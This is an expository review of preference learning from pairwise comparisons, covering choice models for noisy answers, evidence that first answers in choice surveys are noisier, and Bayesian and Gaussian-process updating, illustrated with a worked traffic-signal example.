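# Learning a user's preference function from comparisons when the early answers are noisy

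## Asking a user to compare policies

Preference learning from comparisons lets a computer system infer what a particular person wants without requiring them to describe it. The system shows the user two or more policies, and the user says which is better. A policy is a rule for acting, such as a timing plan for a set of traffic lights, a robot arm's way of handing over a cup, or a chatbot's way of answering questions about dinner. After some number of answers, the system picks or trains the policy it expects the user to like most.

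Most of these methods assume that a user's answers come from an underlying preference function, which gives every policy a number for its worth to that user. This is usually called a utility function in work on decision support and a reward function in work on robots and language models. The system cannot observe this function, so it has to infer it from the user's choices. The assumption can fail, since, as *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) points out, no single scalar function fits every pattern of pairwise preference. For example, if someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, then X would have to be worth more than itself. Most methods make the assumption anyway, because one number per policy is enough to tell the system which policy to choose.

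### Why not write the objective down?

An engineer could instead write the preference function by hand. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how this usually goes. For a water reservoir with a power plant, the engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a reward for power output, and a penalty for every time step in which irrigation falls short. A learning algorithm then finds a policy that does well on the total. The engineer looks at the behaviour, changes the numbers and runs the algorithm again until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this process "semi-blind", because the search ends at the first acceptable policy and a weighting that nobody tried may give a far better one. It is also hard to know how to change the numbers, because doubling the reward for power need not double the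 power output. The engineer also ends up setting the trade-off between floods and harvests, which is a decision for a government or the people around the lake.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate this drawback with the example of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. Researchers first trained a controller on a single hand-made reward and got acceptable results. In a later study, researchers tried several preference functions on the same task, and some of the resulting policies were better than the original ones. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes reward design as trial and error, in which a small numerical mistake can change the behaviour a lot.

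Written instructions and demonstrations also have problems. A user can tell a language model in a prompt what she likes, but Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* that this can be mentally demanding, and imprecise when her preferences are complex. A user can also show a robot what to do by steering it. Bıyık (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, explains that such demonstrations are often poor because remote control is difficult, the robot may have many joints, and human attention is limited. A user who steers a robot arm badly may still see immediately which of two motions is better.

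### Why not ask for a score?

In principle, scores carry more information than comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) points out that a score out of 100 can take a hundred values, while a comparison yields a single bit. The order can also be worked out from the scores, but not the reverse.

People use numerical scales inconsistently. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) remark in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* that nobody naturally likes a film to degree 0.4, and that the number a person gives can shift with mood or even the weather. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) adds that raters need careful training before they share a scale, and that even trained raters drift apart, or drift from their own earlier scores when they repeat the experiment on another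 day. In the experiments of *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, individual scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons. Estimates from comparisons were more accurate, provided that the noise in the comparisons was low enough, so a run of wrong answers can remove the advantage of comparing.

In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), a study of feedback on language models, annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, once singly and once with two responses side by side. When the researchers turned both sets of scores into orderings, the orderings disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to people attending to different qualities when they see two responses together. The result casts doubt on scores, but it doesn't clearly favor comparisons, because it shows that the form of the question changes the answer without showing which answer is closer to what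 the person wants.

Comparisons are not reliably faster than ratings. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 participants watched video clips of simulated agents and gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 pairwise preferences. Part of this gap arises because a preference requires watching two clips and a rating only one. The gap was widest for a running robot whose paired clips looked very similar. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which tested computer-generated gestures that accompany speech, participants instead finished a page of comparisons about 6 seconds sooner than a page of ratings, and the two methods led to very similar results.

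Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, take a sensible middle position that makes use of both ratings and comparisons. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings take little effort and show roughly which items are good, while comparisons are better at separating the close ones near the top. Their setting has many evaluators, who may mean different things by a thumbs-up. A single user avoids that problem, but what the user means by a thumbs-up can still drift from day to day.

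### Three settings

Evidence about learning from comparisons comes from three settings, which differ in what the user sees and how the system uses the answers.

In one approach, a planning algorithm computes a set of policies, each the best for some possible user, and the user then has to find her own among them. She usually sees a table of each policy's expected scores on each objective. Zintgraf and colleagues tried this with the city of Amsterdam. They simulated two rush hours of traffic in one of the city's busiest areas under 256 signal settings and measured 11 objectives, all delays and queue lengths for different directions and kinds of traffic. They removed every setting that another setting matched or beat on all 11, which left 75. Two of the city's traffic experts then searched the 75 by comparing pairs and, separately, by ranking, and stopped when they were satisfied. They needed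 22 and 20 queries with pairs, against 8 and 12 with rankings. Both experts ended on the same setting when they ranked, but on different settings when they compared pairs. Nobody knows either expert's true preference function, so we cannot tell from the study whether that difference was one of taste or of error.

When a system learns a reward for a robot or other agent, the user compares pairs of trajectories, which are recorded or simulated stretches of behaviour. The system then uses the inferred preference function to produce new behaviour that the user has never seen, rather than to choose from a finished set. Bıyık covers simulated driving, home robots and powered leg braces. Answers are scarce. In the user study of *CRED* (2026), 25 participants answered just 6 comparisons per task, and the researchers then ran the inferred rewards on physical robots.

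**Adapting a language model to one person.** The user compares texts or pictures that a model has generated in reply to her request. Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 people online and had them compare dinner suggestions (10 comparisons from a pool of 20) or designs for a video-game hero (20 comparisons from a pool of 40). Each person then judged the system's final pick against the model's default reply. Among people who followed their own tastes about dinner, the pick after 5 comparisons beat the default 79% of the time, and the pick after 10 beat it 86% of the time. A random reply from the pool beat it 44% of the time. These results suggest that a few answers can help a lot, at least when the task is short and the user knows what she wants.

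### Once round the loop

The system follows much the same steps in all three settings. It starts with a collection of candidate preference functions, or hypotheses about the user. Often a hypothesis is a list of weights. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) describes the usual form as a weighted sum of objectives, popular partly because the software that searches for solutions often cannot handle anything else. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), a hypothesis is instead a point in the same space as the items, and the user prefers whichever item is nearer to it. The prior is the set of probabilities the system assigns to the hypotheses before the user answers any questions.

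Zintgraf and colleagues show the user only achievable policies, because asking about an impossible one would waste a question and might raise false hopes.

Users are most often asked to choose between two options, which the logic-puzzle paper attributes to the lower mental load. Bıyık also studies asking them to pick the best of several options, rank them all, or move a slider to show how much better one is. Zintgraf and colleagues had 50 people choose among job offers that differed in salary, days at home and probation time. People gave about 15 pairwise answers a minute, compared with 8 to 10 rankings or groupings, and reached offers of similar worth with each method, but they most often named ranking as their favourite. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts who could compare whole groups of behaviours gave more preferences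 and had a lower error rate than with pairs, and the policies trained on their answers were better in seven of ten sessions.

A user asked to compare two policies sometimes prefers neither, and common practice is to discard such answers. Drago and colleagues argue that if one driving style is faster and the other safer, a user who declines to choose is behaving rationally, and her refusal shows where her objectives conflict.

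The system then updates its probabilities, raising those of hypotheses under which the user's answer was likely and lowering the others, to get the posterior. The update requires a choice model, which is a formula for how likely each answer is if a given hypothesis is true, and a method for revising the probabilities.

Once it has the posterior, the system chooses the next comparison. The choice matters because the user will answer only a small fraction of the possible questions. Amsterdam's 75 settings make 2,775 pairs, and the experts answered about 20. A badly chosen pair can waste the user's effort even when the answer is correct. Goldberger and Rudi give the example of comparing what turn out to be the two worst items, which reveals almost nothing about the best.

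The loop stops when the user is satisfied, the system reaches its question limit, or further answers look unlikely to change the result. The system then installs the plan, trains the robot or returns the text.

### An invented example: three signal plans

A hypothetical city must choose between three signal plans for one junction. Engineers have scored each plan on car flow and pedestrian comfort, with higher scores better. Plan A scores 9 for flow and 2 for comfort, plan B scores 6 and 6, and plan C scores 2 and 9. No plan beats another on both counts, so the best choice depends on how much the user cares about flow and comfort.

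Suppose that the worth of a plan to the user is

worth = w × flow + (1 − w) × comfort,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. A user with a high w cares mostly about cars. The system considers three hypotheses, w = 0.2, w = 0.5 and w = 0.8. For plan A under w = 0.2, the worth is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, and the other entries follow in the same way.

| Plan | Flow | Comfort | Worth if w = 0.2 | Worth if w = 0.5 | Worth if w = 0.8 |
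|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

The best plan is C under the hypothesis w = 0.2, B under w = 0.5, and A under w = 0.8. B is always worth 6, so it is the safe choice when the system has no information about the user's w.

The user's true w is 0.2, so she cares mainly about pedestrians and strongly prefers plan C. The system first asks her to compare A with C, and she says A is better. Perhaps she misread the columns, or had not yet thought about what it is like to cross that road on foot. Her answer is a mistake by her own standards, but the system cannot detect this. The answer fits w = 0.8 well, contradicts w = 0.2, and is little evidence either way about w = 0.5, under which A and C are worth the same.

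If the system trusts her answer and acts on it immediately, it installs plan A, which is worth 3.4 to her. She could have had a plan worth 7.6, so she loses 4.2 (this loss is called regret). If the system ignores her answer, there was no point in asking. Pădurean and colleagues built their method to treat every answer as free of noise, and it worked well for their users, who were choosing dinners. But this user's first answer is wrong, and it is the only one the system has. The system has to determine how much that one answer should change its estimate of her preferences.

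## How noisy answers are modelled, and whether first answers are noisier

To learn from the answer "A is better than C", the system must work out how likely the user was to give that answer under each hypothesis about her. A choice model supplies this probability. If the user never makes mistakes, she always picks the policy with the greater worth. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) start with this error-free rule in *POLAR*, a paper on a software toolbox for tuning walking robots and exoskeletons to a person's taste, but replace it because they expect real answers to contain noise. In the signal-plan example, the error-free rule would give the user's actual answer a probability of 0 under the true hypothesis, w = 0.2, so one mistake would rule out the truth. Most other choice models allow for mistakes, but they make different assumptions about which comparisons people get wrong.

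### The logistic model

The usual choice model carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A over C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (worth of A − worth of C))).

The probability depends on the gap in worth and on the reliability, β. If β is 0, the user is equally likely to choose either option, however large the gap. As β grows, her answers come closer to the error-free rule.

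Under w = 0.2, the true hypothesis, plan A is worth 3.4 and plan C is worth 7.6, so the gap is −4.2. With β = 0.5, the probability of choosing plan A is 1 / (1 + exp(2.1)), or 0.11. A user who mainly cares about pedestrians would therefore still choose plan A, as this user did, about one time in nine. Under w = 0.5 the two plans tie and the probability is 0.50. Under w = 0.8 the gap is +4.2 and the probability is 0.89.

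Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, explain where such a formula could come from. For each question, the user judges each option by its worth plus a random error, and picks the option with the larger total. The errors might come from limited attention, a passing mood or a misperception of the question. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with one tail stretched out, the probability of each choice is exactly logistic, and β is 1 divided by the scale of the errors.

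β multiplies the gap in worth, so only their product affects the answers. If the engineers had multiplied every score by ten, β = 0.05 would describe the same user. A value of β therefore means nothing unless we know the scale of the worths, and designers who copy β from another project may assume a much more careful or careless user than they intend.

### Other assumptions about mistakes

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, with errors that follow a normal distribution. The probability is then

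P(A over C) = Φ((worth of A − worth of C) / c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and a larger c means noisier answers. With c = 3.4 this gives almost the same probabilities as the logistic model with β = 0.5, as long as the gaps are moderate. The two come apart over gross mistakes. If the gap between A and C were three times as wide, at 12.6, the chance of a wrong answer would be about 1 in 550 under the logistic model and about 1 in 9,500 under the Gaussian one. A system that uses the Gaussian model would have to treat such an answer as very strong evidence against the true hypothesis. Tucker and colleagues tried both curves and found that the logistic one performed better, which they put down to its heavier tails.

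In a constant-flip model, the user knows which policy she prefers but reports the opposite with a fixed probability ε, regardless of the size of the gap in value between the two. So P(A over C) is 1 − ε if A is worth more to her and ε if C is worth more.

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses a threshold instead. The user answers correctly whenever the gap in worth between two policies is larger than a small number, and otherwise reports that they are indistinguishable, so she never picks the worse one. This assumption makes it possible to prove how few queries are enough, but it rules out the mistake in the example, where the user rejects a plan worth more than twice as much to her as the alternative.

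The table shows the chance of a wrong answer for each pair of signal plans when the user's true w is 0.2. The 11% flip rate and the threshold of 2 are illustrative.

| Pair | Gap in worth | Logistic, β = 0.5 | Gaussian, c = 3.4 | Constant flip, 11% | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 4.2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| A and B | 2.6 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |
| B and C | 1.6 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0 ("indistinguishable") |

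Under the logistic model, errors are most common on close pairs. For two plans only 0.2 apart, the chance of a wrong answer would be 0.48, but such an error does the user little harm. Under the constant-flip model, the user errs just as often on pairs that are far apart, where a wrong answer does more harm.

Which model fits better depends on why people make mistakes. Someone who struggles to tell plan B from plan C will err mostly on close pairs. Someone who presses the wrong button, or reads the columns the wrong way round, can err on any pair. Real users presumably do both, and a simple formula covers both cases:

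P(A over C) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × the logistic probability.

With ε = 0.05, the chance of a mistake is at least 5%, however wide the gap in worth. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that a uniform error rate describes preference data for language models poorly, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. This favours letting the error rate depend on the comparison, though not necessarily only on the gap in worth.

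Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, give each pair its own reliability. In their model, the user and the items, such as films or dishes, are points in a space, and she prefers whichever item is nearer. If reliability is constant, items that are far apart tend to differ more in their distance from the user, which makes her answers more dependable. Dividing the reliability by the distance between the items cancels this effect, so how dependable an answer is depends only on how far the user is from the midline between them. In another version, reliability decays exponentially as the items become less alike, which would suit a user who finds it hard to compare very different things.

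In the signal-plan example, the choice between these versions affects which question is easiest. Plans A and C are about twice as far apart in their scores as either is from B. Under the ordinary logistic model, A against C is the easiest of the three questions for this user because the gap in worth is largest. If reliability fell quickly with distance, it could be the hardest. Whether opening with a stark contrast gets a clear answer therefore depends on how reliably people compare very different plans.

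Some apparent mistakes also come from the question rather than the user. Shao and colleagues give the example of a trip to the airport. Driving takes 40 minutes nine times in ten, but 3 hours if there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. If the system shows the user one ordinary drive and one subway ride, she may well choose the drive, even if she would never accept a one-in-ten chance of missing her flight. Her answer is correct for those two trips, but it is wrong as a choice between the policies of driving and taking the subway. Shao and colleagues avoid this by showing a small set of outcomes with their probabilities, which together match the policy's expected scores.

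### Rankings

The standard model for ranked answers bears the names of Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, and it treats a ranking as a series of choices. The user picks her favourite from the whole set, then her favourite from what remains, and so on. At each step the probability of picking a policy is

exp(β × its worth) / the sum of exp(β × worth) over all the policies still available,

and the probability of the whole ranking is the product of the steps. With two policies this is the logistic model again. The first step on its own covers questions in which the user only names the best of several options, one of the forms of feedback that Bıyık studies.

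Suppose the user had ranked the three plans in the order A, B, C instead of comparing A with C. With β = 0.5 and w = 0.2, the chance that she puts A first is 0.08, and the chance that she then puts B ahead of C is 0.31, so the probability of the ranking is about 0.02. It rises to 0.17 under w = 0.5 and 0.50 under w = 0.8. The ranking is about 21 times as likely under w = 0.8 as under the true value, w = 0.2, compared with about 8 times for the single comparison. Because a ranking carries more information than a pair, a wrong ranking can also mislead the system more.

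The model treats each step as a separate choice with its own independent errors. A user who has misread the columns will reverse the whole ranking because of one mistake, but the formula will treat that mistake as two independent errors.

Tucker et al. and Canal et al. both multiply the probabilities of separate answers, which is correct only if the errors are independent given the user's preference function. If they are, and each answer has an 11% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers to the same question is wrong only about 3% of the time. But if the user misreads the columns in the same way each time, three answers are no better than one.

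### How often people contradict themselves

Chen and Liu cite evidence that people choosing between risky prospects are consistent about 75–85% of the time on average. If this means giving the same answer when a question is repeated, we can calculate an error rate from it. Two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with independent errors at a rate e, the chance of agreement is (1 − e)² + e². Consistency of 75% then implies that about 15% of answers are wrong, and 85% implies about 8%. The 11% in the example falls inside this range. The real error rate could be higher, because the calculation leaves out any mistake that a person makes the same way twice.

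The share of noisy labels varies much more in data for training language models. Pan and colleagues estimated it for five public preference datasets. Among the three that people labelled, the estimates were 3.58% for HelpSteer, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP. The estimate was 6.09% for UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled, and 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, which combines human and machine labels.

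Pan and colleagues calculated these rates as the share of examples flagged by Cleanlab, a program that identifies labels likely to be wrong. The rates don't measure how often people contradict themselves, because Cleanlab cannot distinguish a careless label from a sincere one that reflects an unusual taste, and large datasets contain the tastes of many people. The rate for SHP is also close to 50%, the error rate at which two-way labels would carry no information, so it may reflect a poor fit between the program and the data more than guessing by annotators. Still, the rates vary too much to assume that the noise rate for one source of preferences applies to another. The 58% disagreement between ratings and comparisons in *Peering Through Preferences* is a different quantity, because the form of the question changed.

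We can't tell from these numbers when in a session the errors occur. A constant β implies that they are spread evenly, but the concern is that they cluster at the start, when the system has no other answers to rely on.

### Are the first answers noisier?

Most of the evidence on whether first answers are noisier comes from choice experiments. In these surveys, economists ask people to choose repeatedly between versions of a good with different features and prices, to estimate how much they would pay for each feature. Each question is called a choice set. Economists often report the variance of the errors instead of the reliability β. In the logistic model this variance is proportional to 1/β², so halving β quadruples it.

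Carlsson, Mørkbak and Olsen (2012), in *The first time is the hardest*, asked people to make 16 choices about chicken breast fillets. The last eight choice sets were identical to the first eight, so a difference between the halves cannot come from one half having harder questions. The error variance was lower in the second half, mainly because it had been very high in the first two choice sets. People's preferences about price also differed between the halves.

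In an earlier working paper under the same title, Carlsson, Raun Mørkbak and Bøye Olsen (2010) attributed the difference to the first choice set alone. The amount people would pay rose significantly for two of four features, but neither increase was significant once the first choice set was left out. They concluded that people were learning how the task worked (institutional learning) rather than what they wanted (preference learning). In the published version, they also allow for limited preference learning. Both versions support the fairly narrow claim that the first answer or two were much noisier than the rest, and neither gives a reason to distrust the whole first half of a session. The second half also repeated questions people had already seen, so some of the improvement may come from repetition.

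Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012), in *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, studied question order more broadly in a survey about tap water. They separated the effects of a question's position from the effects of what came before it, such as a cheap offer that makes the next one look expensive. They tested for changes in what people preferred and in how random their answers were, and found robust evidence of ordering effects. Letting people see the choice tasks in advance changed the pattern of the effects on preferences but did not remove them, so surprise at the later questions cannot fully explain them.

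Other tests on repeated two-way choices, with both real and hypothetical stakes, found no significant learning or fatigue, and a comparison across several surveys found no clear decline in reliability as people worked through the questions. *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited* (Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene, 2014) describes the earlier evidence on ordering effects as mixed. Fatigue in particular seems to be less of a problem than one might fear. Carlsson and colleagues reported no sign of it in their working paper, even with 16 choices.

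Familiarity may matter more than how many questions the user has already answered. Marsh and Phillips (2012), in *Difficult Choices*, studied which respondents gave the noisiest answers in a choice experiment about a river. Error variance was lower among people who had seen the river and people who rated their own understanding highly. Those who spent more time on a task also answered more reliably, up to a point. Similarly, if the signal-plan user has crossed the junction on foot every day for years, her first answer may be as good as her tenth. Her answers may still be noisy after ten questions if she is judging a road she has never visited from a table of scores.

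These numbers may not carry over directly to a robot or a chatbot, because the respondents were reading descriptions of goods and the results pool many people. The surveys do suggest that a noisy start is common enough to plan for, that it may last only a question or two, and that some users will not have one.

### A mistake or a change of mind?

All of this assumes that the user already had a preference and that her early wrong answer failed to match it. On another view, people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and they form one while answering. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. An early answer can then be sincere even if the user later abandons it. The signal-plan user may have sincerely favoured plan A at first because she thought of car delays first, then changed her mind when later questions made her picture the crossing.

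In an exoskeleton example from Tucker and colleagues, a user may suggest a faster gait and then find faster gaits uncomfortable once she has walked with them. Their toolbox treats this as noise, and they recommend a higher noise setting for users' suggestions than for comparisons. That is a reasonable precaution, but the user learned something by trying the gait that she could not have learned by thinking more carefully beforehand.

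Seemingly minor features of a survey can also change people's preferences. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* reports on an online survey about climate policy, in which people answered questions about their attitudes before they valued any policy. The order of the attitude questions could substantially change people's opinions about features of the policies, and with them the amount they were willing to pay. This is hard to explain if people start with a fixed preference and report it with random errors, because random errors should not push the average in one direction.

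With many respondents, economists can distinguish slips from a shared change of mind, because slips scatter answers around the same preference while a shared change of mind moves the average. The chicken study has signs of both, since the error variance fell and the published version also reports a change in preferences about price. Distinguishing them is much harder with one user. If she chooses A over C and later C over A, a slip and a change of mind explain her answers equally well.

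Only the product of β and the gap affects the answers. If a user's preferences become twice as strong during the session, with the balance between cars and pedestrians unchanged, her answers will look exactly like those of someone whose preferences stayed the same while her reliability doubled. So a fall in measured error variance does not prove that people have become more careful, since they may have come to care more. Marsh and Phillips raise a related concern that, when comparing people, differences in reliability can be mistaken for differences in taste.

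### Letting reliability change over a session

A system can allow for a noisy start by giving β a different value for each question. For question number t, the logistic formula keeps its shape, and β becomes

β(t) = β(late) − (β(late) − β(first)) × r^(t − 1),

where r is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how long the noisy start lasts. If β(first) = 0.25, β(late) = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the first three questions have reliabilities of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.44. The first answer, "A over C", now has a probability of 0.26 under w = 0.2, 0.50 under w = 0.5 and 0.74 under w = 0.8. It is still evidence for w = 0.8, but it is only about 3 times as likely under that hypothesis as under the true one, instead of about 8 times. The findings on chicken fillets suggest an even simpler rule, with a low β for the first question or two and a constant β afterwards.

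Greene, Czajkowski and Giergiczny (2012), in the working-paper version of *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, did not assume any particular curve. They modified standard choice models to estimate a separate scale, which plays the role of β, for each choice task in a survey about the management of Polish forests. They could do this because many people answered each task. A single user gives only one first answer, and from that answer alone the system cannot tell low reliability from an unusual preference. It has to estimate how reliability changes from earlier users' answers, or fix the pattern in advance. The system will give reliable answers too little weight if β is set too low, and unreliable answers too much weight if it is set too high.

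Another option is to start with a practice question and discard the answer. *Learning how to choose* describes this as a suggested remedy for randomness in people's initial choices, but warns that the practice question may influence later answers, for example through the prices it contains. A practice comparison in which one plan is better on every objective would at least show whether the user is reading the columns correctly.

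A low β for the first question deals well with slips but is the wrong correction for a change of mind. If the user was learning the task, her first answer stays unreliable, and her third is as trustworthy at the end of the session as when she gave it. If she was working out what she wants, the third answer may also become out of date, and a system should trust each answer less the more time her preference has had to change since she gave it. Bıyık addresses the harder case of reward functions that change over time. For a signal plan that a city will keep for years, the system should surely aim for the preference she ends up with, so an answer that was right when she gave it can still lose its value.

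## Updating the estimate after each answer

A choice model gives the probability of each answer for a given preference function. The system has to work in the other direction and infer the preference function from the answers. Every method for doing this uses the answers so far, a choice model, and an initial assumption about what users tend to want. Depending on the method, the result may be a single value of w, a list of probabilities, or a distribution over whole functions.

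### One best-fitting value

The method that takes the least computation finds the w that makes the user's answers most likely. It works badly after one answer, because "A over C" becomes more likely as w rises, so the best-fitting user has w = 1 and does not care about pedestrians at all. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) describes the same problem in sport, where a player who wins five games out of five gets an estimated 100% chance of winning the next.

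The usual remedy is a penalty on extreme values. The system picks the w that maximises

log P(answers given w) − λ × (w − 0.5)².

The first term is higher when w explains the answers well. The second subtracts a penalty that grows as w moves away from equal weights, and λ sets the size of that penalty. With β = 0.5 and λ = 10, the first answer moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.61. With λ = 2 it moves to 0.75, and with λ = 30 only to 0.55. Plan A is worth more than plan B when w is above 0.57, so after this one answer the system would install A if the designer had set λ to 2 or 10, and B if the designer had set it to 30.

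This penalty has the same effect as a normal prior centred on 0.5, and the penalised estimate is the most probable w given that prior and the answers. Setting λ = 10 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.22. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) tunes the strength of such a penalty from the comparisons. One answer from one user is too little data to tune λ, so a system that serves individuals has to set it from earlier users' data or its designer's judgement.

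Another way to build in a penalty is to add invented results to the data. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives each item its own strength and adds one fictitious win and one fictitious loss per item, which guarantees that a best fit exists. For the three signal plans, with β set to 1 and an imaginary opponent of strength 0, the answer "A over C" gives A a strength of 0.53 and C a strength of −0.53. The predicted chance that the user picks A over C again is 74%. Plan B stays at 0 because each plan has a separate strength, so the system learns nothing about B from an answer about A and C. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* also considers invented games between two real items, which pull their strengths together. Standard logistic regression software can run both versions.

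A penalised fit takes almost no computing time, even after hundreds of answers. But it produces only a single number, such as 0.61, which doesn't show whether it is based on one answer or fifty. A single weight also cannot describe a user who insists on a comfort score of at least 5 and, once that is met, cares only about cars.

Richer formulas can describe such users if there are enough answers to fit them. Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016), in *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*, give each objective its own rising curve and multiply the curves together. Their system accepts "equal" as an answer and refits the curves by maximum likelihood after every answer. They tested it on simulated users, with ten questions per objective, and measured the rank correlation between the learned and true orderings of 10,000 options, where 1 is a perfect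 match. The correlation was about 0.86 for a user who simply weighted one of two objectives twice as heavily as the other. It was about 0.67 when the user wanted to minimise one objective and keep the other above a threshold, and only about 0.3 with two thresholds and three objectives. Part of the reason may be that in most random pairs both options broke a threshold, so the simulated user answered "equal", which gave the system little information.

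### Bayes' rule over a short list

If the system has a finite list of hypotheses, it can keep a probability for each one, starting from the prior. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance of that answer under the hypothesis, then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for the first answer, "A over C", with β = 0.5.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of "A over C" | Prior × chance | Posterior |
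|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.2 (true) | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.036 | 0.07 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| w = 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.297 | 0.59 |

The wrong answer cuts the probability of the true preference function from 0.33 to 0.07. If the system gives the first answer half the usual reliability, to allow for early noise, the posterior probabilities are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49.

The system can average over the posterior to predict the user's answers and to choose a plan. The predicted probability that she would pick A over C again is 0.70. The expected worth is 6.6 for plan A, 6.0 for plan B and 4.4 for plan C. If the system has to act now, it therefore installs A, and the user loses 4.2, just as she would if the system had assumed she had answered correctly. Keeping the other hypotheses helps only if the system continues to ask questions.

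For the next answer, the posterior becomes the new prior. If the user corrects herself and picks C over A, the probabilities become 0.22, 0.56 and 0.22. They don't go back to a third each, because the two plans tie under w = 0.5, and a user who sees no difference between them is the most likely to contradict herself. The order of the two answers doesn't matter if both are equally reliable.

Because the posterior summarizes all the answers so far, the system can discard them. In *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison*, Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues (2021) work on hearing aids, where the user compares two settings at a time. In their model, each user has one ideal setting, and other settings are worth less the further they are from it, at a rate that differs for each control. The system learns both the ideal and the rates. They note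 that updating step by step saves the device from storing the data and lets it follow a changing preference. But a system that has discarded the original answers cannot later give the first few less weight if they turn out to have been unreliable.

Each update takes one multiplication per hypothesis, so updating three hypotheses takes almost no computation. But the list grows quickly with the number of objectives. Amsterdam's traffic experts had 11, and there are 184,756 ways to divide weights among 11 objectives in steps of 0.1, or about 30 million in steps of 0.05. Particle methods avoid updating the full list by keeping a limited, weighted sample of hypotheses. However, even a very long list of weights contains only weighted sums, so none of its hypotheses describes the user with a comfort threshold.

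### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process can model the preference function without requiring us to choose a formula for it. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the worths of any group of policies have a joint normal distribution. Chu and Ghahramani (2005) showed how to learn a preference function this way from pairwise answers in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*.

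The prior gives every policy an average worth of 0, with some spread, and makes the worths of similar policies move together. In their simplest version, the correlation between two policies is exp(−κ/2 × squared distance between them), so a small κ means that worth changes slowly from one policy to the next. The choice model is the Gaussian one, Φ(gap in worth / c). The system then finds the most probable set of worths, f, by minimising

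−(sum over the answers of log Φ(gap / c)) + ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f,

where Σ is the table of prior covariances between the policies. The first part is large when the worths contradict the answers. The second part is large when they vary more sharply than the prior allows, which makes this a penalised fit once again. The function is convex, so it has no false minima for the computer to get stuck in. Chu and Ghahramani also choose κ and the noise level from the data, by finding the values under which the answers as a whole were most probable.

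Suppose κ = 0.04, the prior standard deviation is 2 and c = 3.4. The correlation is 0.61 between plans A and B, but only 0.14 between A and C. After the first answer, "A over C", the average worth of A rises to 0.64 and that of C falls to −0.64. B stays at 0 because its scores are equally far from A's and C's. The answer also affects plans that the user has never seen. A fourth plan, with 8 for flow and 3 for comfort, rises to 0.54 because it resembles A.

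A Gaussian process can represent thresholds, diminishing returns and most other smooth shapes, but this flexibility means that its prior contains very little information about the user's preferences. For example, the prior does not favor more comfort over less. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of different policies in the comparisons, so ten times as many policies take about a thousand times as long. Chu and Ghahramani point out that this number is often much smaller than the number of answers. The computing time hardly matters for one person answering twenty questions, but *Pseudo Inputs for Pairwise Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2012) notes that it limits the method to small problems, and proposes a sparse version that scales better.

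### Why the posterior needs an approximation

Multiplying a bell curve by the S-shaped curve of the choice model gives a lopsided curve instead of another bell curve. The answer "A over C" makes large gaps in favour of C very unlikely but leaves large gaps in favour of A almost as likely as before. The exact posterior has no simple formula that the system can use to calculate averages.

The most common shortcut is the Laplace approximation, which Chu and Ghahramani use. It centers a bell curve on the posterior's peak and matches its width to the curvature there. In the signal-plan example, the peak is at a gap of 1.19 between A and C and the true average is 1.28, so the error is small. It grows as answers become more reliable. If the user never made mistakes, the peak would be at a gap of 0, while the average would be 2.1.

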